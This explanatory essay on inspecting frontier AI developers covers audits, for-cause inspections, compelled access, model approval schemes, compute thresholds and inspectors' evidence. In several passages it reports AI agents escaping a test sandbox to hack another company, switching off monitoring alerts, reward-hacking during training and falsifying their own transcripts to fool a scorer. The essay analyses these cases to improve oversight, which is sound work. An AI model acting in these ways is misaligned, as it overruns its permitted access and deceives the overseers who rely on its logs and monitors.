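# Inspecting AI developers: routine audits, for-cause inspections and compelled access

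## What it means to inspect an AI developer

Inspecting an AI developer means checking whether a company that trains advanced AI models does what the law and its own published commitments require. The inspector may be a public official or a private body working under a public law. The inspection covers the company's records, staff, computer systems and decisions as well as its models. Banks, food plants and nuclear power stations have had inspectors for generations, but AI developers have had very little inspection. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judge in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems face less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts.

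An incident at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made the matter pressing in July 2026. OpenAI announced that one of its AI agents (a model that carries out computer tasks independently) had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broken into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. The agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to the Associated Press report *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The trouble began in OpenAI's internal testing, which an authority that looked only at the products OpenAI sells would have had no reason to examine.

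### From training to release

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, begins as a huge file of numbers called weights. A training program feeds it text and other data, compares its predictions with what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. The trained weights contain the model's capabilities, so anyone who steals a copy of the file has the model. Developers then train the model further by fine-tuning it on chosen examples and by using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program reinforces the behavior that scored well.

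Outsiders can't see whether the security around a company's model weights is weaker than the company has claimed. Nor can they see whether staff have any way to detect a model straying when it runs code and uses tools during reinforcement learning. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI itself asked California to make developers monitor models for such break-ins during training and evaluation, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

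Developers test a model both during and after training. In a model evaluation, staff or outside testers give the model tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a practice network, and record how far it gets. An evaluation can fail unnoticed. The testers may give the model too little time or too few tools to show what it can do, or the results may arrive after managers have settled the release date. Brundage and colleagues note that public documents seldom give the exact conditions of a test or show whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. The test environment may also leak, as OpenAI's did.

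Developers also use models inside the company to write code and run experiments, often before any customer can use them. This internal use has no launch date and no outside users to complain. In its lawsuit over the July incident, California cites OpenAI's October 2026 disclosure, from which the public learned that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

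A model's release is the visible part of a developer's work, but even then outsiders can't always tell whether the developer followed the rules. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model that OpenAI placed in the "high" cybersecurity category of its own risk framework. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. Readers can follow both positions from the public documents, but the evidence of what staff did before the release is in OpenAI's internal records.

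### What a safety framework promises

That risk framework is a safety framework, a developer's written protocol for assessing and reducing severe risks. The developer usually names a dangerous ability, sets a threshold for it, describes how to test whether a model has crossed that threshold, and commits to certain safeguards if one has. For instance, a framework might require that any model able to break into well-defended networks run only on machines that cannot reach the internet.

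California turned such promises into legal duties with SB 53, a 2025 law archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later rounds of training. Its heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, because a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

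SB 53 lists ten subjects the framework must address, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. It leaves the substance to the developer, so a lax threshold and a strict one could both satisfy the list. The state can then hold the developer to its own text. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation if the developer departs from that text or makes a materially false statement about following it.

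New York's RAISE Act, as amended, copies most of California's statute, including the computing and revenue thresholds. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which may write further reporting rules. Neither statute requires an audit or gives officials a right to inspect.

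A published framework lets the public see what to expect of a company and notice vague or missing commitments, but it is weak evidence of conduct. Both states let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets and security, and the reports that accompany a new model need only summarize the risk assessments. A developer may also revise its framework and publish the change, with reasons, up to 30 days later, so anyone checking an event from three weeks ago would first have to establish which version applied. Developers have good reason to withhold much of the missing information, since a full description of a lab's defenses would help an attacker. This is why Brundage and colleagues hold that transparency alone cannot justify trust in these companies, and that somebody independent has to read the material withheld from the public.

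### Reports, evaluations, audits and inspections

People often use these words loosely, but the differences matter. Suppose a developer's framework contains the promise above to test models with strong hacking skills only on machines cut off from the internet.

**Self-reporting** means that the developer itself says whether it kept the promise, for example by stating in a release document that it did or by notifying the state when it did not. SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident", which AGORA's copy gives in full, shows the limits of such notification. Theft of weights or loss of control counts if it results in death or injury, and so does harm from one of the extreme risks. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and materially raises the extreme risks. A break-in at another company in which nobody is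 hurt does not clearly fit any of these categories, so the Hugging Face attack may have fallen outside the reporting duty, though the clause on deception makes this arguable.

**Model evaluation** would show how good the model is at hacking, so the developer would know whether the promise applies. It would not show anything about the network cables. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole organization by one component in isolation. In their view, risk comes from how software, hardware and governance interact, and harm can come from a model the company never releases.

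**An audit** checks whether the developer has kept its promise. Someone independent of the developer reads the network configuration and test logs, interviews the engineers, and compares all of it with the framework. How much the result can be trusted depends on the auditor's access. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance, and an auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, so even a good audit must for now trust some of what the company provides. Developers that give auditors access today usually do so under a private contract, and they have considerable say over the timing, the scope and what the auditor may publish.

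**An official inspection** may involve the same logs and interviews as a private audit, but the inspector acts for a public authority under a statute, decides what to examine, and can start proceedings based on the findings. A private audit can still serve an official function when a law requires it and the report goes to the state.

### Three steps of oversight

Regulators in many industries rank these tools from least to most forceful. For AI developers, the order would be routine audits, then for-cause inspections, then compelled access. A trigger is the event or evidence that moves a case to a more forceful tool.

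A **routine audit** happens on a schedule and requires no suspicion of wrongdoing. The developer knows weeks or months ahead that it is coming and roughly what it will cover. The auditor might sample a handful of tests from the past year and ask for the logs of each. A developer that refuses breaches whatever law requires the audit, which exposes it to a penalty and gives the authority a reason to look more closely.

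A **for-cause inspection** starts when the authority has specific information that something has gone wrong or that a new danger has appeared. In the running example, an engineer might report that a test machine had a working internet connection, or the auditor might find that two weeks of logs are missing. The information need not prove a violation, but it should be definite enough that the inspectors know what they are looking for. They give only a few days' notice, or none, because the logs in question may be easy to alter. The consequences of refusing an inspection at this stage vary by statute. Refusal may bring a separate fine, and it gives the authority grounds to seek an order. One possible source of tips is employees with safety responsibilities, whom SB 53 protects when they report violations to the attorney general.

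**Compelled access** begins when a company refuses access or the authority has good reason to expect a refusal. The authority then uses a court order, a warrant, or a demand backed by heavy penalties. It usually has to show that the law permits the inquiry and that the material is relevant. A regulatory inspection may need less evidence than a criminal search. A subpoena, a formal demand for documents or testimony, gives the company a deadline, while officers with a warrant can arrive unannounced. A company that defies a court order can be held in contempt of court, with fines that grow until it complies.

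California's response to the Hugging Face attack resembles the upper part of this sequence, although the state is using its general powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation after the incident and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, as the California Department of Justice announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The state sued on November 16. Bonta's office maintains that the scope of the problem is still unclear because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and published detailed findings, according to the Associated Press. The suit relies on laws against public nuisance and unfair business practices, so a court may decide the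 case without ruling on whether OpenAI followed its safety framework.

### Why the force rises in steps

One reason is that few officials can read a training log, and those who can are expensive to hire. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information. It still argues that they can judge whether a company's practices are adequate more easily than they can write detailed rules for them. It therefore recommends broad principles at first, close oversight of how developers meet them, and urgent investment in regulatory staff. This approach makes each inspection harder, because judging adequacy takes more skill than checking compliance with a rule. Routine audits spread the few skilled staff thinly across every developer, and triggers show where to concentrate them.

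Inspections should also be proportionate, because they take up engineers' time and expose secrets to more people, any of whom might lose or leak them. A company that nobody suspects has a fair claim to advance notice and an inspection of limited scope, but that claim weakens as evidence against the company builds up.

Then there is the threat. Scholars of regulation often draw enforcement as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base and severe sanctions at the tip, on the theory that companies cooperate at the bottom because they can see the top. Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the tip. Let *p* be the chance that the authority detects a violation, *F* the fine, and *c* what the company saves by skipping a safeguard. The fine alone deters only if *p* × *F* is greater than *c*. Under SB 53, *F* is at most $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any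 company large enough to face it. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, that fine deters only savings below $100,000. Inspection raises *p*. Raising *F* takes stronger remedies, like those California now seeks from OpenAI: court-ordered changes to its practices and the surrender of profits. (Reputation and the fear of lawsuits also count, so the arithmetic understates the real pressure.)

The weakness of any such sequence is that it is slow. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems. An authority that had to work through every step in order could arrive long after the developer had replaced the model in question. A scheme for AI would have to let officials skip steps when the danger is grave.

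### Who requires what in December 2026

Legislators have so far enacted parts of this scheme, and several are not yet in force. California's duties have applied since January 2026, while New York's begin on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois adds a yearly private audit. Two law firms, Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* and Cooley, agree that the audit duty starts in 2028, but Morrison Foerster dates the law itself to January 2027 and Cooley dates it to January 2028. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models, and ComplianceHub.Wiki dates the Act's enforcement powers over such models to August 2, 2026. US federal testing rests on agreements with the developers, as Tom's Hardware described in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The FRONTIER Act, a federal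 bill that would add some audit duties, was still under revision at the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

| Jurisdiction | Main requirement or power | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | Published safety framework; incident reports | In force |
| New York | Published safety framework; incident reports | Enacted; in force from January 1, 2027 |
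| Illinois | Framework and incident reports, plus a yearly private audit | Enacted; audits from January 1, 2028 |
| European Union | Commission can demand access to models | In force since August 2, 2026 |
| US federal government | Testing of models by agreement with developers | Voluntary |

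## Why approving each model leaves gaps

Audits and inspections follow a company's conduct over time. Many proposals for AI start instead from product approval, under which a developer may not release a model until an authority has cleared it. Approval is appealing because the authority acts before the model reaches the public. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved medicines this way for decades, and since 2023 witnesses before Congress have asked for something similar for AI. The need to send inspectors into the companies as well depends on how much approval would miss.

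### How a drug gets to market

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a regulator's power to require a firm to run tests before it takes some further step, such as selling a product, and to use the results to decide whether the firm may take that step.

A drug company begins with a particular molecule. It tests the molecule on animals, registers it with the FDA as an investigational new drug, and then tries it on people. Phase I trials test for basic toxicity in people without the disease. Phase II and III trials measure safety and benefit in patients. The company sends the results to the FDA in an enormous dossier, and if the reviewers approve it, the company may sell that molecule. After approval, the FDA can still order more trials, collect reports of side effects, inspect factories, change the label or withdraw the drug.

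The United States adopted this system after a disaster, as Salvador recounts in *Certified Safe* (2024), a blueprint for approving AI models. In 1937 a company sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after checking its flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. A 1938 law required firms to show that a new drug was safe, but gave the FDA only 60 days to object. Amendments in 1962 raised that to 180 days and required trials to test whether the drug works. FDA reviewers now take six to ten months.

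The tests and the veto strengthen each other. A drug company follows the FDA's rules for trials, and runs more trials than it would choose to, because it can't sell its drugs otherwise. Since the newest drugs earn the most, even a rich company wants the reviewers to think well of it when it next applies.

All this depends on conditions that Carpenter and Ezell describe. The regulator can say exactly what the product is and who makes it. It knows most of the harms to look for (liver damage, for instance, has well-established measurements and statistics). It can see the trials because hospitals, funders and outside statisticians take part. And a company would struggle to sell a secret drug, since insurers pay only for recognized treatments.

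### The case for a gate

Salvador's scheme for AI borrows mainly from how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. A developer must get permission before training a model with more than some large amount of computing. Its application describes the model, the timeline, how capable the developer expects the model to be at each stage, and the security around it. While the regulator monitors training, it and the developer agree on requirements for release and an experiment to test each one. One requirement might be that the model gives a novice no real help in growing a dangerous pathogen, and the experiment might compare novices who have the model with novices who don't. The developer runs the experiments after training, and the regulator checks them. If the model passes, the regulator issues a card that sets the conditions of release and the developer's duties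 afterwards.

This approach fits AI fairly well, because developers already build models in roughly this order and few companies can afford to train the most capable ones. The regulator would also learn things that only the developer now knows. I think the design's greatest strength is that a regulator that must authorize training can insist on good security before there is a model to steal, which would be hard to achieve with a check at release.

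Approval also gives a regulator leverage that fines lack. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) says that a regulator has the most power just before a product enters the market, and that fines are often little more than a budgeted expense for large technology firms. By a rough calculation, if a new model would add $1 billion a year to a developer's revenue, a 30-day wait would cost the developer about $82 million, or 82 times California's maximum fine for one violation. The institute also credits the FDA with making drug companies find out how their products work, because they had to provide evidence before they could sell them.

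In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) wants Congress to require that someone determine whether each frontier model is safe before it is released. Developers now submit models for federal testing voluntarily and can stop at any time. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does the testing on a budget of $15 million, which Sexton considers too small for systematic work. Even the FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill on auditing developers, would not require anyone to determine whether a model is safe to release.

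### Two versions from Washington

The federal government began with a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. President Trump created it on June 2, 2026, through the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, uses a classified benchmark to decide which models the scheme covers. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order states that this part of it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

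A scheme like this reaches only the developers that join it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that such a scheme could miss risks if the government defines the covered models too narrowly or the review is too short to find them.

The government's next steps looked less voluntary. On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the public lost access to them. Sexton says the controls came after another company found a way around Fable's safeguards and told officials, and without any finding that Fable was riskier than its rivals. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and it released the model widely only after the administration agreed. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration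 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats these steps together as licensing without a statute. The center is a critic of the administration, and a request is not a legal ban. But OpenAI confirmed the request, and the administration reportedly finished its framework in August without publishing it. The government therefore had something close to the FDA's veto, without a public list of the tests developers needed to pass.

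Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants a statute. Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* grants that responsible companies have cooperated but argues that the country can't count on that always being the norm. On November 10, 2026, Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. MeriTalk describes its main terms:

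- Before a covered model's first release, and again before deployment after substantial modifications, the developer must give the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.
- The NSA looks for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons.
- The review lasts 30 days, and the government can extend it by another 30. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* specifies that it can do so only once.
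- The developer must generally carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but it may go ahead if the government misses its own deadline.

Under the last term, an understaffed NSA would clear models by running out of time. The 60-day maximum is also the period that Congress gave the FDA in 1938 and tripled in 1962. A developer shouldn't have to wait indefinitely for an agency that can't keep up, but the deadline makes the strength of the approval process depend on the size of the agency's staff.

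The bill's review is also deliberately narrow. A model could pass while its developer was breaking several promises in its safety framework, as long as the broken promises were unrelated to those few dangerous abilities.

### What counts as the product

A drug contains the same molecule from month to month, but an AI system may change after it is approved. The developer can fine-tune the weights, and either the developer or a customer can change the scaffolding, which is the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes or call on other models. Carpenter and Ezell point out that either kind of change can alter the risk. Requiring fresh approval for every change would overwhelm the regulator with applications, but requiring it for none would let the system in use diverge from the one that was approved. The American AI Security Act draws its line at "substantial modifications",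 so its effect depends on who decides which changes are substantial.

Some changes don't alter the weights. Many current models do better on hard problems when the operator gives them more computing time. A regulator that tested a model with ten minutes per task hasn't tested what the same weights can do with ten hours.

Evidence about AI systems is also hard to pool because the systems keep changing. When thousands of patients take the same drug, each report of a side effect adds to what doctors know about it, but lessons from an incident with last month's version of an AI system may not apply to this month's.

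New information can overturn a verdict even when the system stays the same. The way around Fable 5's safeguards came to light after release, when another company reported it to officials. By Sexton's account, those officials had taken no part in earlier safety evaluations. Drug regulators face the same problem, and they lose much of their leverage once a product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies.

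### Harms that nobody has listed

Drug reviewers can work with probabilities because they know roughly which events to count. Carpenter and Ezell describe two kinds of uncertainty that can prevent this for AI. Under what economists call Knightian uncertainty, people can list the possible harms but have no basis for assigning them probabilities. Under "radical uncertainty", the list is incomplete.

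Even when a harm is known, a model that passes every test for it may still cause it. If a model passes all *n* tests, testers can be 95 percent confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, and a model that handles 100 million requests a day would then fail about 30,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but attackers look for cases the testers didn't think of, and a model may behave better when it is being tested.

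No number of trials helps with harms that aren't on the list. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, with the stress tests that financial firms ran before 2008. Those tests modeled bad scenarios, but none with a severe enough fall in house prices.

These limits don't mean that a regulator should block whatever it can't fully measure. Carpenter and Ezell warn against choosing the harshest response just because someone can imagine a catastrophe, and they say the poor fit reflects the field at the time, which better testing could change. Testing has since improved. A regulator can learn quite a lot from a test before release about dangers that experts can define, such as help with a known class of pathogen, but much less about what a general-purpose system will do across millions of different jobs.

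### Risk before release, or without one

An AI model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it, whereas a failed drug that stays off the market rarely hurts anyone. A thief can run stolen weights, and in 2026 models under test broke into other companies' systems. Requiring approval before release comes too late to prevent either problem. Salvador's permission to train would deal with part of this, but the regulator would grant it based on security measures that the developer must then keep up for months.

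Internal use is even harder to cover by approving each model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why a model used inside the company may be riskier than the version customers get. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which developers train to comply with any request. The model may be able to read private code, change experimental code and start training runs on the developer's servers, which outside customers could not have it do. It may also change continuously, since no customers depend on a stable version.

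Kwon and Casper find that the laws treat internal use unevenly. The EU's AI Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, yet its definition of "putting into service" includes a company's own use. A model that helps write its own successor could plausibly count as either. California and New York cover internal use, but their duties apply to models that a developer uses "extensively" inside the company, and neither state defines the word. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from 2025, defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer. The bill would let officials request code and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask.

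The June executive order has a similar gap. Its 30 days run back from the date the developer plans to give the model to trusted partners, so the period never begins if the developer keeps the model to itself. Salvador lists unsanctioned deployment, including deployment inside the company, first among the obstacles to approval regulation.

### The 10²⁶ line

A scheme that reviews models one at a time needs a rule for which models to review. California and New York count the operations used in training and set the threshold at 10²⁶. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year fell below that threshold, including some that advanced the frontier.

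Suppose a developer covered by California's law trains one model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and later, using better methods, a more capable one with 6 × 10²⁵. The first model makes the company a frontier developer, and if its revenue is high enough, it must keep publishing and following a safety framework. The second is not a frontier model, so the duties that attach to each new frontier model, such as the report at release, don't apply to it, even though it is more capable. The law wouldn't cover a company at all if its models all stayed below 10²⁶ operations, however capable they were.

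The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. That would catch both models in the example, and the Commission can designate others on different grounds. But a lower threshold only delays the point at which equally capable models fall below it. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and fall below the European threshold in the third.

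Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) anticipated this problem in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, using the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics and almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. They also doubt that anyone can count the operations cleanly. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations on the main run, 2 × 10²⁵ on repeating part of it after a crash, and 2 × 10²⁵ on having another model write training data. The model is covered if all three count, because the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, but not if only the main run counts.

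Outsiders can't settle such a question from public information. Kaplan noted that public estimates of the computing behind Claude models have typically been too high. An authority relying on those estimates could wrongly conclude that a model fell under the law, and only the developer's records would show the mistake.

A threshold can also cover too many models. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will cross any fixed line with models that are far from the frontier, and scarce officials will spend their time on them. A legislature could let the regulator update the number, but the regulator would still need to find one that corresponds to danger. Naming the dangerous ability directly, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, gives developers a reason not to look for it if finding it would bring them under regulation.

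### Regulating the company instead

Their alternative is entity-based regulation, which attaches duties to the company and its conduct. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug manufacturers. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's own processes can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. Similarly, an AI developer might let a rival government steal a secret training method, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the committee that was meant to stop a dangerous release. None of these is a property of a model. They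 also describe a company with two models. One is a highly capable agent that knows nothing secret about pathogens, and the other is a much weaker model that does. Each might pass a review by itself, and the danger would come from using them together.

Their approach also removes much of the argument over what counts as a new model. The law could require a covered developer to report at fixed intervals on new abilities and dangerous tendencies in anything it is training, storing or running. The developer would also report between those dates whenever it made a decision likely to increase capability greatly, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a change of method.

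A developer could split its spending among subsidiaries so that none reaches $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking, labor and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier, this would be easy to spot. That seems right for a handful of famous companies.

They have a weaker answer to the second objection, which is that a rule aimed at the biggest spenders will miss most of the danger if dangerous abilities spread to cheap models. They maintain that the leading developers would still pose distinctive risks and need oversight, but they admit they have no very good proposal for everyone else.

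Spending is also a proxy, and better methods could let a small company reach the frontier while staying below any spending threshold. For now, this looks less serious than the problem with the 10²⁶ threshold. Kaplan called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, even though single training runs have needed less of it than outsiders thought. A developer can spend heavily on experiments and then use what it learned to train a frontier model cheaply. A test based on total research spending would count those experiments.

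California law already combines the two approaches. A company becomes subject to the law by training a model, but many of the duties concern the company's conduct. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this a sensible intermediate step, though it keeps the weaknesses of the numerical threshold that triggers it.

### The FDA's own experiment

The FDA has tried judging companies instead of products. Its Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot began in 2017 with nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Samsung and Verily. They made or planned to make software that counts as a medical device, such as a program that looks for an irregular heartbeat. Developers update such software far more often than manufacturers redesign a pacemaker, and the FDA wanted to avoid a full review each time. It would assess how well a company built and tested its software and handled problems. A company that did well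 would get a quicker review of each product, or in some cases none, and would then share data on how the software performed in use.

The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022. In its closing report, the agency concluded that it couldn't implement the approach under existing law and would need new authority from Congress. Three Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith, had questioned the legal basis as early as 2018. The agency also had too few products to try the approach on, and it couldn't make participants hand over information the law didn't already require.

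Pre-Cert is therefore weak evidence about whether regulators can judge a software company well, since the FDA never got to run the full program. It does show what happens when an agency tries to do so with volunteers and without a statute. Pre-Cert was also meant to give good companies less product review, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan want duties that cover what product review can't detect. If an AI law copied the Pre-Cert bargain, regulators would need to be confident in their appraisals of developers, because one with an excellent reputation could still release a dangerous model.

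### Putting the gate and the inspector together

Approval puts the burden of proof on the developer, which inspection can't easily do. The developer has to make the case for a model before it can be used, whereas if an inspector finds a problem with a model already in use, the authority has to make its case while the model keeps running. An approving authority can also demand an experiment that nobody has run, while an auditor who reads last year's test logs learns only about the tests the developer chose to do.

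The FDA both approves drugs and inspects the factories that make them. An AI regulator could likewise put standing duties on the company, inspect it for compliance, and require formal approval only for a few decisions that are hard to reverse. These would include starting a training run that the developer expects to yield much greater abilities, giving a new model wide access to the company's own systems, and first releasing a model to the public. The developer would have to notify the regulator of such decisions regardless of how much computation was used to train the model.

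Approvals and inspections would then support each other. Thirty days is very little time to understand an unfamiliar company and its model, but it might be enough for reviewers whose colleagues had inspected the company that spring and already knew how it ran its tests. Approval would also give inspectors precise conditions to check. If the authority approved a model on condition that certain safeguards stayed on, an inspector could use the logs to see whether they had. The authority could suspend the approval after a serious breach, which is a heavier threat than a $1 million fine.

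Requiring approval for each model would give the government a great deal of power over a valuable industry. Sexton worries that an administration could use a veto for reasons other than safety, and proposes making decisions to block a model time-limited and as reversible as possible. The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Staffing is also a constraint. Sexton would raise the federal testing center's budget from $15 million to at least $100 million a year, but even then, a duty to review every release could leave few people free to visit the companies. Fewer visits would weaken the approval requirement, because outsiders would be unlikely to notice if a developer began using a model internally before clearance.

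## What inspectors need to see, and how secrets are protected

An inspector checking whether a developer has kept to the conditions of an approval, or to its own framework, needs evidence that is mostly inside the company: the model, its training and testing logs, records of computing use, release decisions, incident files, security controls and what staff know. Each can settle some safety claims but is no help with others.

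### What the evidence can settle

Running the model is the most direct way to check a claim about what it can do. If a developer claims that its model won't write malicious software, an inspector can ask the model for some in several hundred ways. But the answers won't show whether the developer ran similar tests before release, or whether another of its models would comply. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for judging a developer by its most visible or best-behaved model. A developer usually also has research models, previews for partners, versions tuned for particular customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product, so even an accurate audit of the flagship can miss the riskiest system.

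Testing logs can confirm that a test took place, when, for how long and with which tools. Training logs can show which behavior the training program rewarded. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues that a bad tendency may appear midway through training and disappear from view before the final version, which is the one everybody tests. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Apollo wants outside assessors to see intermediate copies of the model, the training data and the model's recorded attempts, as well as how the developer responded to warning signs. OpenAI's own review of the Hugging Face attack supports Apollo's case. It found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that the behavior was then reinforced.

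Logs can also be wrong. The agents in that attack worked out how to make one command look like another in their own transcripts. METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The falsification was small in scale, and the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than an inspector. Still, an inspector should ask whether a model could have altered its own log, and should prefer a copy stored where the model couldn't reach it.

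Records of computing use help inspectors check a developer's claim that it has no undisclosed models, which is otherwise very hard to verify. Suppose a company's chips could have performed 10²⁷ operations in a quarter, and the company can account for 7 × 10²⁶. The missing 3 × 10²⁶ might be idle time, customer traffic, or a training run three times the size of California's threshold. The records can't show what a model learned from a run. Brundage and colleagues warn that such accounting is technically difficult, so less thorough audits will have to take the company's figures on trust.

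Release checklists and sign-offs can show who approved a release, when, and what information they had, but not whether their reasoning was sound. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which also drew on some non-public material, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. An inspector who checked only that the report existed would have missed this problem.

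Incident files show what staff noticed and what they did about it. A short file may mean that the company had few incidents or that it missed them. Inspectors can test this by staging a harmless incident and checking whether it appears in the file.

Inspectors can test security controls by trying to break in. If they fail, that confirms the routes they tried were closed that week, but it doesn't prove that nobody has already copied the weights. Inspectors can also easily test the wrong system, since a company may protect its public product well and leave its training servers exposed. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen.

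Staff can explain how a developer makes decisions in practice and which written procedures people ignore. But they may misremember or protect colleagues, so interviews are often most useful for finding out which files to request.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, judge that audit findings about a model go out of date fastest, because people keep discovering new ways to attack it. Findings about logging and access controls stay valid longer, and those about a company's decision-making stay valid longest.

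### How far inside the model

Outside testers usually send a model text through an interface and read its replies. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, call this black-box access. If the developer allows it, this can include reading the model's raw reasoning, switching off its filters or using a helpful-only version. But testers still learn only from the outputs they see, so they can easily miss a dangerous answer that the model gives once in 10,000 tries.

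With grey-box access, testers see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive words gives the chance of a whole answer, so testers can calculate how likely an answer is without waiting for it to appear. For example, a five-word answer whose words have probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.25 has a chance of 0.0001, or one in 10,000. Grey-box testers may also fine-tune the model on their own examples, which can bring out an ability that the model's refusals had hidden.

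White-box access covers everything inside the model. Testers can read and change its internal activity as it works, and see how a small change to any weight would alter the output. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which such methods uncovered dangerous abilities that questioning alone had missed. The developer can provide this access without handing over the weights, by keeping them on its own servers and letting testers run agreed operations on them remotely or on site.

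The labels aren't standard. Charnock and colleagues count the model's raw scores for each possible next word as grey-box access, while Brundage and colleagues include them in their most basic package. A law or contract would therefore do better to list the permitted operations than to promise "grey-box access". (An EU rule on employee-level access approaches the question from another direction.)

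Deep access is also of little use if inspectors don't have enough time. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. In a week, testers can run their existing tests, but they usually can't build new ones or rerun the ones that failed.

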